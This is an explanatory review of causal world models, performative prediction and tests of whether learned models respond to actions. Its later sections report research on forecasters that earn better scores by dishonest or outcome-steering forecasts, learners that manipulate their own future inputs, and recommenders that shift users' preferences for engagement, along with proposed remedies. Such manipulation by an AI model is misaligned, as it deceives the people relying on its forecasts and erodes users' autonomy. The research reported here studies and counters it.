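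Better training can reduce the second term to zero by making the forecast equal to P̄. The first term is the mutual information between action and outcome, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. No forecaster that ignores the action can get below it.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a left door, which always leads into a garden, or a right door, which always leads onto a street. The best forecast that ignores the agent's action gives each outcome a probability of ½, so its error is log₂(1/½), or one bit, whichever door the agent picks. A model that takes the action as an input can have zero error.

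Ignoring an action adds little prediction error when the action has little effect. In the film example, a recommendation raises the average chance of watching from 0.50 to 0.52. For a forecaster that knows nothing about users' tastes, ignoring the recommendation increases its error by about 0.0003 bits per user. Its overall accuracy would be almost the same as if it had accounted for the recommendation, even though it attributed no influence to the recommender.

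### When the model has less information than the policy

An agent can confound its own data in the same way as the demonstrator with the hidden coin. In the bear example of Rezende and colleagues, the reward is 1 for hugging a teddy bear and −0.5 for hugging a grizzly, and the model's input does not include which bear the agent met.

The size of the model's error depends on how well the agent behaved. Among logged hugs, the share that involved a teddy is

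P(teddy | hug) = ½π(hug | teddy) / [½π(hug | teddy) + ½π(hug | grizzly)].

An agent that hugged at random would get a share of ½ and learn the correct average reward for hugging, 0.25. If it hugged 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, the share would be 0.9 and the model would predict 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. An agent that never made a mistake would learn to expect a reward of 1. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and consistently found that models learned from better policies overestimated the reward more.

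Random behaviour would remove the bias, but in a complicated environment a random agent rarely reaches the interesting situations. One solution keeps the competent policy and splits each decision into two steps. The agent first forms an intended action, z, using everything it can see. It then usually carries out z, but occasionally takes a random action instead. The model learns how often each intention arises, and what reward follows each combination of intention and executed action. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, the model would learn the following:

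| Intended action | Share of visits | Chance of a teddy | Average reward if it hugs | Average reward if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 50% | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 50% | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

Always hugging is worth ½ × 0.85 + ½ × (−0.35) = 0.25, as it should be. Hugging only when the agent intends to is worth ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0 = 0.425. Both are below the reward of 0.6 for staying at home, so the agent stays there. The calculation is an instance of *backdoor adjustment*:

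P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) × P(y | z, a).

Conditioning on the intention works because the bear affects the executed action only through the intention. Given the intention, the remaining variation in the action is random noise, which gives exchangeability. The noise also provides positivity, since without it the log would contain no hugs that followed an intention to run. A little noise is enough in principle. Rezende and colleagues used a 1% chance of a random action in their planning experiments. With two actions, the executed action would then differ from the intended one about once in 200 encounters.

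Designers can choose z from anything in the agent that lies between its observations and its action. The agent's full internal state carries the most information but takes a lot of computation to model. The intended action takes little, but a plan can then respond to the bear only to the extent that the intended action contains information about the bear.

The corrected model also did better in tests with trained networks. In a version of Pac-Man, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model produced food in about half of its simulated visits to one side, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model produced it too often. The planning algorithm MuZero was partly resistant to the problem because it also estimates the value of the first action separately. That estimate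 is sound because the model has all the information the agent had when it chose that action.

The fix makes the model reliable when the agent's policy changes, but does not protect it against other changes, such as more grizzlies moving into the forest.

### Adjustment, instruments and randomisation

Outside the agent's own circuitry, adjustment requires positivity, meaning that each action being compared had some chance of being taken in every relevant situation. It also requires recording enough of the common causes of action and outcome to block their influence. Adjusting for something the action itself changes, such as whether a user opened the film's page, can remove part of the effect under study.

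One way to handle an unrecorded cause is to infer it. In *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to estimate fixed but invisible properties, such as mass and friction, from how objects moved, and then to predict what would have happened if an object had started somewhere else. They prove that the answer can be recovered if the estimate converges on the true hidden properties and those properties account for all the confounding. Mass affects every collision, so the assumption is reasonable for blocks and balls. It would fail for Yu's coin, which affects only the action and outcome it is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues also intervene on the state of the world, such as an object's position, and average over the agent's actions, so their method as presented does not isolate the effect of an agent's own action.

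An *instrumental variable* can sometimes recover an effect without any record of the confounder. An instrument changes how often the action occurs, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action. The film service described earlier shows its film to nine in ten fans and one in ten other users, but in this case nobody recorded who is a fan. On some evenings, only six in ten fans see the recommendation because of a server fault unrelated to who is watching.

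| | Users shown the film | Users who watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal evenings | 50% | 51.0% |
| Evenings with the fault | 35% | 50.7% |

A 15-point drop in recommendations reduced viewing by 0.3 points, so each recommendation adds 0.3/15 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, to viewing. This is the correct effect, whereas the raw gap is 50 points.

We can check in the log that the fault changed how often users saw the recommendation, but we generally can't check the other two requirements there. If the fault also slowed the whole site and lowered viewing by another 0.3 points, the estimate would double to 4 points, and we couldn't detect the error from these figures. The estimate also applies only to users whose treatment the instrument changed, here some of the fans. If the fault hid the film from some users while showing it to others, the ratio could be wrong even for them, unless everyone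 responds in the same way. Finding a good instrument usually depends on knowing about some chance event in the setting, such as the sudden surges of visitors that researchers used to study recommendations on Amazon.

A service that controls the action and randomises it does not need these assumptions. If it decides by lottery who sees the film, taste cannot influence the decision, and both groups contain fans and others. Randomising also requires far fewer users in this example. An experiment needs about 9,800 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the 5% significance level. The server fault moves only 15% of users from one treatment to the other, so the same precision would require about 436,000 users on each kind of evening.

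A system need not randomise every decision. It can mostly follow its normal policy and occasionally act at random, as long as it records the probability of each action. Rare exploration makes estimates noisy, because the analyst weights each action by the inverse of its probability, so an action with a probability of 0.005 gets a weight of 200. Some actions are too dangerous to try at random. Randomising users separately can also mislead if they influence each other, for instance if people who saw a recommendation tell friends who did not.

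### What an adaptable agent must have learned

These results show that a log often contains too little information to identify the effects of actions. A second line of theory concerns what an agent must know to cope well with change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

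In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone alters the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or flipping it, or by choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows what the change is and responds with a policy, but cannot retrain. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment, and who must allow for its effects without first experimenting on anyone.

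If the agent acts optimally under every such change, its policies are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences the utility, including all the probabilities in it. The theorem excludes tasks in which the same decision is best in every environment, since an agent could do well at those without knowing anything about the environment. It also excludes rare coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

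A small example from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how the reconstruction works. Put in terms of a switch and a lamp, the agent scores 1 for guessing correctly whether the lamp is on. With the switch down, the lamp is off with probability 0.7. An outsider who does not know this figure can find it by questioning the agent:

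1. Told that someone has set the switch to down, the agent guesses "off".
2. Told that someone has forced the lamp on, it guesses "on".
3. Told that the first change will happen with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, it expects 0.7q from guessing "off" and 0.3q + (1 − q) from guessing "on". These are equal when q = 5/7.

The outsider raises q until the guess changes, which happens at q = 5/7, and solves for the 0.7. With the switch up, the lamp is on with probability 0.9. When that case is mixed with forcing the lamp off, the guess changes at q = 5/9, and the outsider recovers the 0.9. Because the lamp's probability of being on depends on how somebody sets the switch, the outsider can conclude, without having observed either one, that the switch influences the lamp.

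Real agents are not optimal, but Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents whose regret stays below some bound under every change. The reconstructed probabilities are then approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the bound while it is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the reconstructed model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

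Richens and Everitt's proofs assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This assumption holds for an image classifier, but not for a robot or a recommender that changes what people watch. They expected the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan proved an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). "Mediation" here means that the action affects the utility through the environment.

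According to the earlier workshop paper, which gives the switch-and-lamp example in abstract form, reconstruction in this setting requires the agent to be exactly optimal under every mixture of changes. The outsider must also know at the start which variables the action directly affects, and with what probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler and earns a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using water. The outsider would have to know how the sprinkler affects the grass, and could then work out how likely rain is in each month. So the algorithm takes the agent's immediate influence as an input and recovers the rest of the environment.

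The requirement is weaker for tasks with many steps. The outsider needs to know only the action's effects within the same time step, and can recover its effects on the next step if the rules of the environment stay constant. If the rules vary, the recovered effects may hold only some of the time. For example, an outsider who observed two consecutive days in a rainy season would find that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, because the soil is already saturated.

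### What the theorems imply for a trained system

The robust-agent theorems are compatible with Yu's because they show what an agent must have learned if it adapts well, but not that any form of training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot adapt well, if its training data do not identify one. Their example is a classifier whose labels cause the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The joint frequencies of labels and features usually fit causation in the opposite direction equally well. A learner with only those frequencies would learn the same policies whichever direction was correct, and for at least one direction those policies would have to fail under some change.

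Good performance is evidence of causal knowledge only to the extent that the tests covered the relevant changes. If a robot copes with new lighting and new table heights, its success is evidence only about its causal knowledge of those two variables. Richens and Everitt's theorems require success under changes to every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. They expect that robustness to fewer changes would still imply some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

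The proof reconstructs a causal model from the agent's responses to many hypothetical changes, using variables that the outsider chooses. Even if the agent were fully robust, its network might not contain a separate component that represents those variables, and the agent might not report its own influence correctly if asked.

The gap between optimal and nearly optimal agents matters most where an agent's influence is small. Suppose a film service could recommend its film to everyone at no cost, but its model gave recommendations no effect. The service would lose at most 2 percentage points of viewing per user, and an evaluation that tolerated that much regret could classify it as robust. At the time of the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on the nearly optimal case for actions that affect the environment.

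## Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative prediction* is prediction in settings where publishing or using the prediction changes the outcome. For example, when a navigation service predicts heavy traffic on one road, drivers take another. When a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, savers may withdraw their money and cause the run.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary training assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. In their setting, people respond to the model once it is in use, so the data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters θ. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ), the intervention of deploying the model with those parameters.

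### Retraining towards a stable forecast

Suppose a shop orders and promotes more of a product when its software forecasts higher sales, so that weekly sales average 10 plus half the forecast. The first forecast is 0, and sales average 10. After retraining, the forecast is 10 and sales rise to 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces average sales of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so it is right on average and further retraining leaves it unchanged. But sales would have averaged 10 under a forecast of 0, so the forecast causes half of the 20 sales.

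The forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether the forecast affects sales. A product that sold 20 a week regardless of the forecast would produce the same log once the forecast had settled. The log then contains only one forecast value, so positivity fails. The earlier weeks don't answer the question either, because sales might have been rising for other reasons while the forecast followed them. The shop could find out by issuing forecasts of 18 in some randomly chosen weeks and 22 in others. Sales would average 19 and 21 respectively if the forecast affects them as described, and 20 in both cases if it has no effect.

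Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ_PS).

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and its slope must change no faster than β as the parameters or the data change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the shop, squared error gives β = γ = 2 and ε = 0.5, so the gap halves each round, from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5. If each unit of forecast added 1.5 to sales, the forecasts would go 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing.

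Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, as might happen when people heed a warning. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Systems that update continually, without retraining from scratch, can also converge to performative stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm does so if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

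### When stable and optimal forecasts differ

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest expected loss once its own influence counts:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ).

The parameters being chosen now appear in both the loss and the distribution. In the shop example, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 20 if the forecast changes average sales but not how much sales vary. The two forecasts differ when a forecast can make the outcome easier to predict.

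Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one version, a forecast q makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2q, and the loss is the squared error.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by nearly 7 percentage points but has the lower loss, because an exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict.

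The distance between stable and optimal parameters is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data, so weak influence keeps them close. With stronger influence they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, which gives conditions under which a designer can search for the optimum directly. In general, neither property implies the other, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Most research has pursued stability, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) reports that optimality requires much stricter conditions. "Optimal" refers only to the loss, so it is not a reason to prefer a model if people in trouble are the easiest to predict.

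### Performative power

Since accuracy does not measure influence, something else has to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power as the largest average change it could cause in the people who use its system:

P = sup_f average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is user u's data under the current system, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is the investigator's chosen measure of change. The supremum, "sup", selects the most influential action available. For the film recommender, let the data be each user's chance of watching. Reversing every decision about who is shown the film would change each user's chance by 2 percentage points, so the service's power is 0.02, although the raw gap in its log is 0.62.

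A firm with little power gains little by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data has an expected loss at most 4LP above the performative optimum. In their market models, personalised decisions increase a firm's power and attractive alternatives reduce it. When two interchangeable firms compete for the same people, each firm's power falls to zero at equilibrium.

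They also derive a lower bound from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21% of the second slot's average click rate. A search engine could swap the top two advertisements for everyone, so its power over clicks is at least 0.0048. This assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks. The figure describes what the firm could do, not necessarily what it has done, and a change in clicks is not necessarily harmful.

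### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast often influences an outcome because doctors use it to decide who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce palliative radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

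Some invented figures make the effect visible. Suppose the two groups are the same size and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a random survivor has a higher predicted survival than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here it rises because using the model has made the worse-off group even worse off, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would think the deployment had gone well.

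A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would detect a change, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But it would not show whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, so helpful models lose calibration too. Retraining would lower the prediction to 20% but leave the treatment rule unchanged, so the patients with fast-growing tumours would still go without treatment. The new model would be performatively stable and well calibrated, and it would rank patients exactly as the original did, with the same AUC of 0.71.

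A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. If nobody used to get an effective treatment and the model directs it to high-risk patients, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC can fall. To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital has to know what treatment patients received before and which of them the new rule treats.

In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, ordinary treatment effects produced harmful models whose AUC did not fall, and in some cases it rose by more than 0.1. Their results cover one yes-or-no patient feature and a past in which doctors treated everyone or no one, and they used no patient data, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens in hospitals. For a real deployment, they recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares their patients'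 outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also proposes intervening to detect whether predictions affect the outcomes they predict.

### Scoring a forecaster whose report matters

The harm in the hospital example was unintended, but a forecaster that maximises its score might have a reason to use its influence. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, but this is guaranteed only if it cannot influence the event. McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956, and most work on scoring rules still assumes it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

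Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the condition. In their model, a forecaster knows that announcing probability p changes the actual probability to f(p). An honest forecast is a fixed point, where p = f(p). The coin's only honest forecast is 75%, but forecasting 83% earns a better expected score. They prove that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

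They also limit how dishonest it can be. For a yes-or-no question under the squared-error score,

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|,

where L is now the steepest slope of f. For the coin, L is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 0.333 away from ½, which allows an error of 0.067. That is exactly the error the forecaster makes.

For questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on L can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report arbitrarily close to the truth. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. For example, accuracy might matter exponentially more near a probability of ⅔ than near ½. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The researchers also simulated 1,000 random patterns of influence over five outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring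 forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.100, with a median of 0.076. These patterns were random mathematical functions, so the numbers don't estimate how far a real forecaster would stray.

Even honest forecasts can contribute to bad outcomes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% self-fulfilling. The squared-error score rewards the 10% and 90% forecasts equally because they are equally far from 50%, though the bank probably survives only after the 10% forecast.

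One remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. The forecaster then chooses each new forecast to score best against the outcomes that the last one produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. This is retraining again, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that it leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Similar results hold for learning methods with low regret and for prediction markets with many small traders. These procedures don't favour one fixed point over another, so the starting forecast determines which one they reach. In the bank example, retraining moves a forecast of 50% down to 10% and a forecast of 70% up to 90%.

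Another approach asks for a separate forecast for each action the decision-maker might take, but only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against what happens. Suppose plan A would succeed 60% of the time and plan B 5%. A forecaster who falsely reports that A is hopeless can get B chosen and score well, because B's near-certain failure is easy to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having two or more forecasters compete for accuracy in a zero-sum contest, so that an easier question no longer benefits them all. It proves that they then have no incentive to influence the choice, and that only zero-sum competition has this property. In a toy environment, zero-sum training also removed a model's learned habit of influencing outcomes faster than removing the reward for that habit did. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) takes a third approach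 for yes-or-no forecasts, using audits and a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### Learners that change their own inputs

Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster that understands its influence. A learner can also exploit its influence without understanding it, if training happens to favour behaviour that makes later inputs easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

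In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step. In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it ought to defect every time. A learner fails either test if it sacrifices present performance to improve its future situation.

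Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though performance was measured the same way. A learner that had happened to make its own future easier scored better at selection time, so more copies of it survived.

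Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent's own previous action was a hidden confounder, because it affected the present reward but the agent could not observe it. Since the agent tended to repeat its actions, cooperation in its data usually followed earlier cooperation, and it credited the present action with the effect of the previous one.

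Moving learners between copies of the environment at each step reduced failures in both tests to nearly the normal rate, because each learner's investment then benefited whichever learner came next. But with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20%.

The same remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where seeing a topic increased a user's interest in it and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy and less below it. The simulation was built to produce drift, so the informative result is that population-based training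 increased it.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how a company might anticipate a recommender's effects on users' preferences before deploying it. Their simulated users choose items according to their preferences, which drift towards what they expect the service to offer. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, so a recommender can gain engagement by shifting people towards those preferences.

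One study compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. It scored each user's choices by the preferences they had at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommender is a counterfactual baseline, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

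| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but what users ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The third recommender was trained to maximise all three scores, so its high total was expected. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the long-term recommender's and slightly lower than the myopic one's.

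A real company could not look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users from logged choices. When they used this model for both training and evaluation, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the estimated sum for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, while the estimate for the penalised one was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The user model was therefore less accurate for the recommender that most needed checking. The simulation was also designed so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, which may not be true of every real service.

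### Assumptions about how people respond

All these results depend on a rule for how people react. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. Their credit-scoring simulation has applicants adjust their features in exact proportion to the model's weights, with no change in who defaults. In Hardt and colleagues' market models, people change their behaviour whenever they would gain more than they lose by doing so. Carroll and colleagues train a user model to learn how preferences change, but they take as given how preferences lead to choices.

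Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) lists extensions to populations whose present state depends on their past, to several learners acting at once, and to designers who have the response rule slightly wrong. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own preferences, and cites surveys in which users reported choosing content strategically. A recommender's influence may therefore depend on whether users suspect that it is influencing them.

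A change in how people respond to a forecast can also look like a change in the world. Suppose the shop's staff come to distrust the forecast, so that each unit of it now adds 0.2 to sales instead of 0.5. Retraining would lower both the forecast and sales from 20 to 12.5. Customers' underlying demand would be unchanged, but the log would look as though they had lost interest in the product.

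## Tests of whether learned world models respond to actions

When researchers can return an environment to an earlier state, they can test a world model directly. They give the model an action, carry out the same action in the environment and compare the prediction with the outcome. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, mostly on simulated robots.

### How a model can ignore its action input

Suppose a robot moves along a line and always steps towards a block at position 0. A model that predicts "one step closer to the block" for every action will make no errors on the robot's log. But if the robot is at position 5 and a planner gives the model a step away from the block, the model will still predict position 4, although the robot would move to 6.

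Nam and colleagues state the shortcut in general form. Let π(s) be the action the demonstrator always takes in state s, and T(s, a) the state that really follows action a. The predictor

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

has zero error on the demonstrations, even though the supplied action a does not appear on the right-hand side. This is a failure of positivity.

Real demonstrators vary a little, so using the action reduces the model's training error, but sometimes only slightly. If the robot steps away from the block once in 100 moves, the shortcut is off by 2 on those moves and its mean squared error is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. A model that predicts video must also predict textures, shadows and backgrounds, and errors in these can add far more to its training error than an occasional unexpected step.

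### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

AnyGoal, a benchmark that Nam and colleagues released in October 2026, tests models on new tasks in environments they were trained in. The physics stays the same and only the goal changes, so a model that has learned what actions do should also be able to do the new tasks. Models train on four base tasks, and eight variants are used only for testing.

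| Base task | Variant without contact | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a marked position | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the mark to form a plus. Anti-goal: push the block away from the mark |
| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and place it elsewhere |
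| Cube: pick up a cube and move it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

In the Push-T demonstrations, an agent far from the block is nearly always moving towards it. Avoid-T requires an agent in similar positions to move elsewhere.

A model might fail a new task simply because it has never seen a certain position or action. To rule this out, Nam and colleagues checked each factor separately, such as the agent's position, the block's angle and the action. Nearly all test values had to lie within the range of the training data. At least 95% had to be no further from the training average than the most distant 1% of training values, and at least 95% had to fall where training values were reasonably dense. Every factor passed in all eight variants. The researchers also measured how rare the full combinations of state and action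 were in training.

Of the five models that learn from images, LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a compact representation of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the image itself. Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors that received the true positions and angles instead of images. In each planning test, the planner tried 300 sequences of 25 actions, refined them over 30 rounds using the model's predictions, and carried out the result. It could replan once. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, for models trained only on Push-T.

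| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85 | 27 | 46 | 57 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85 | 85 | 32 | 51 |
| DINO-WM | 74 | 11 | 41 | 42 |
| DriftWorld | 43 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| IRASim | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| True state, LeWorldModel-style predictor | 93 | 100 | 71 | 81 |
| True state, DINO-WM-style predictor | 92 | 99 | 67 | 81 |
| True state, DriftWorld-style predictor | 89 | 99 | 54 | 76 |

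Three of the four image models that could plan at all on Push-T did far worse on Avoid-T. These failures come mainly from how the image models represent the scene or how the planner compares scenes, rather than from the models learning that "the agent moves towards the block" and ignoring the action. Predictors given the true state were trained on the same demonstrations and succeeded almost every time. A model that ignored the action would give every candidate plan the same score, so the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. The demonstrations therefore contained enough variation to learn how the agent moves in open space.

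The prediction errors support this. The image models' single-step prediction errors on Avoid-T were between 0.71 and 1.59 times their errors on Push-T, a small change compared with the collapse in planning. DriftWorld's error was 29% lower on Avoid-T, but its success rate fell from 43% to zero. Its planner compares predicted and target images pixel by pixel, and a small agent in the wrong corner changes few pixels. Sensorimotor World Model shares most of LeWorldModel's design, but its training also requires that the action can be recovered from successive representations, and its success rate did not fall on Avoid-T.

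TwoRoom separates vision from prediction in another way, because only the agent's position changes and the test images look like the training images. On TR-Route, all five image models predicted 25 steps ahead at least as accurately as on the base task. Planning success still fell for three of them, from 89% to 81% for LeWorldModel, from 90% to 73% for DriftWorld and from 76% to 62% for IRASim, while the other two stayed at 100%. Low prediction error on a new task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is useful for choosing actions.

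Contact remained difficult for the LeWorldModel-style predictor even when it was given the true state. Its success rate was 92% on Avoid-Peg, 74% on Insert-Peg and 17% on Extract-Peg. Its one-step error on Stack-T was 476 times its error on Push-T. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the Push-T error was only about 0.000005, but the fall in planning success from 93% to 71% shows that the extra error mattered. Faulty vision cannot explain these results, because the predictor received no images.

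Nam and colleagues suggest that contact is harder to predict because the outcome depends on more variables. In open space, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and its action, so a model that has seen enough combinations of the two can predict the agent's movement wherever the block is. When the agent is pushing the block, the outcome also depends on the block's position and angle, so the training data have to cover many more combinations.

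### Measuring sensitivity to the action

None of these success rates shows directly whether a model neglects its action input. Nam and colleagues measured that in LeWorldModel by holding the state fixed, replacing the recorded action a with each of nine alternatives a′, and averaging the change in the model's internal representation φ:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

Sensitivity was lower where the goal left the demonstrator little choice. In Push-T, for example, it varied with how the agent approached the block. The shortcut would produce this pattern, which suggests that the model relies partly on the demonstrator's habits in those regions.

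However, the measure has no correct answer to compare against. An agent pressed against a wall will stay put whichever of several actions it takes, so an accurate model should predict the same outcome for each. Nam and colleagues therefore caution that a low score does not mean the predictions are wrong. Checking whether they are wrong requires carrying out the alternative actions.

### Replaying the same action in a simulator

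*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test of whether world models respond to actions. It covers 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots and has 1,750 action sequences. For each sequence, the simulator supplied the true outcome from the same starting state. Some sequences repeated an expert's demonstration. The rest applied an expert's actions in a different starting state, slightly altered an expert's actions, came from a trained robot policy, or were sampled widely from the movements the robot could make.

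The models produce video, so the researchers used a separate network to recover the path of each gripper from the generated frames. On footage from the simulator itself, this network was accurate to about 3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees. The researchers compared the recovered path with the true one and checked whether the robot had blurred, broken apart or vanished in the generated video.

All six models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on other actions. The error in the gripper's path, which combines position and rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visually broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the other videos showed smooth, realistic movement that did not match the action, an error that a test of picture quality alone would miss.

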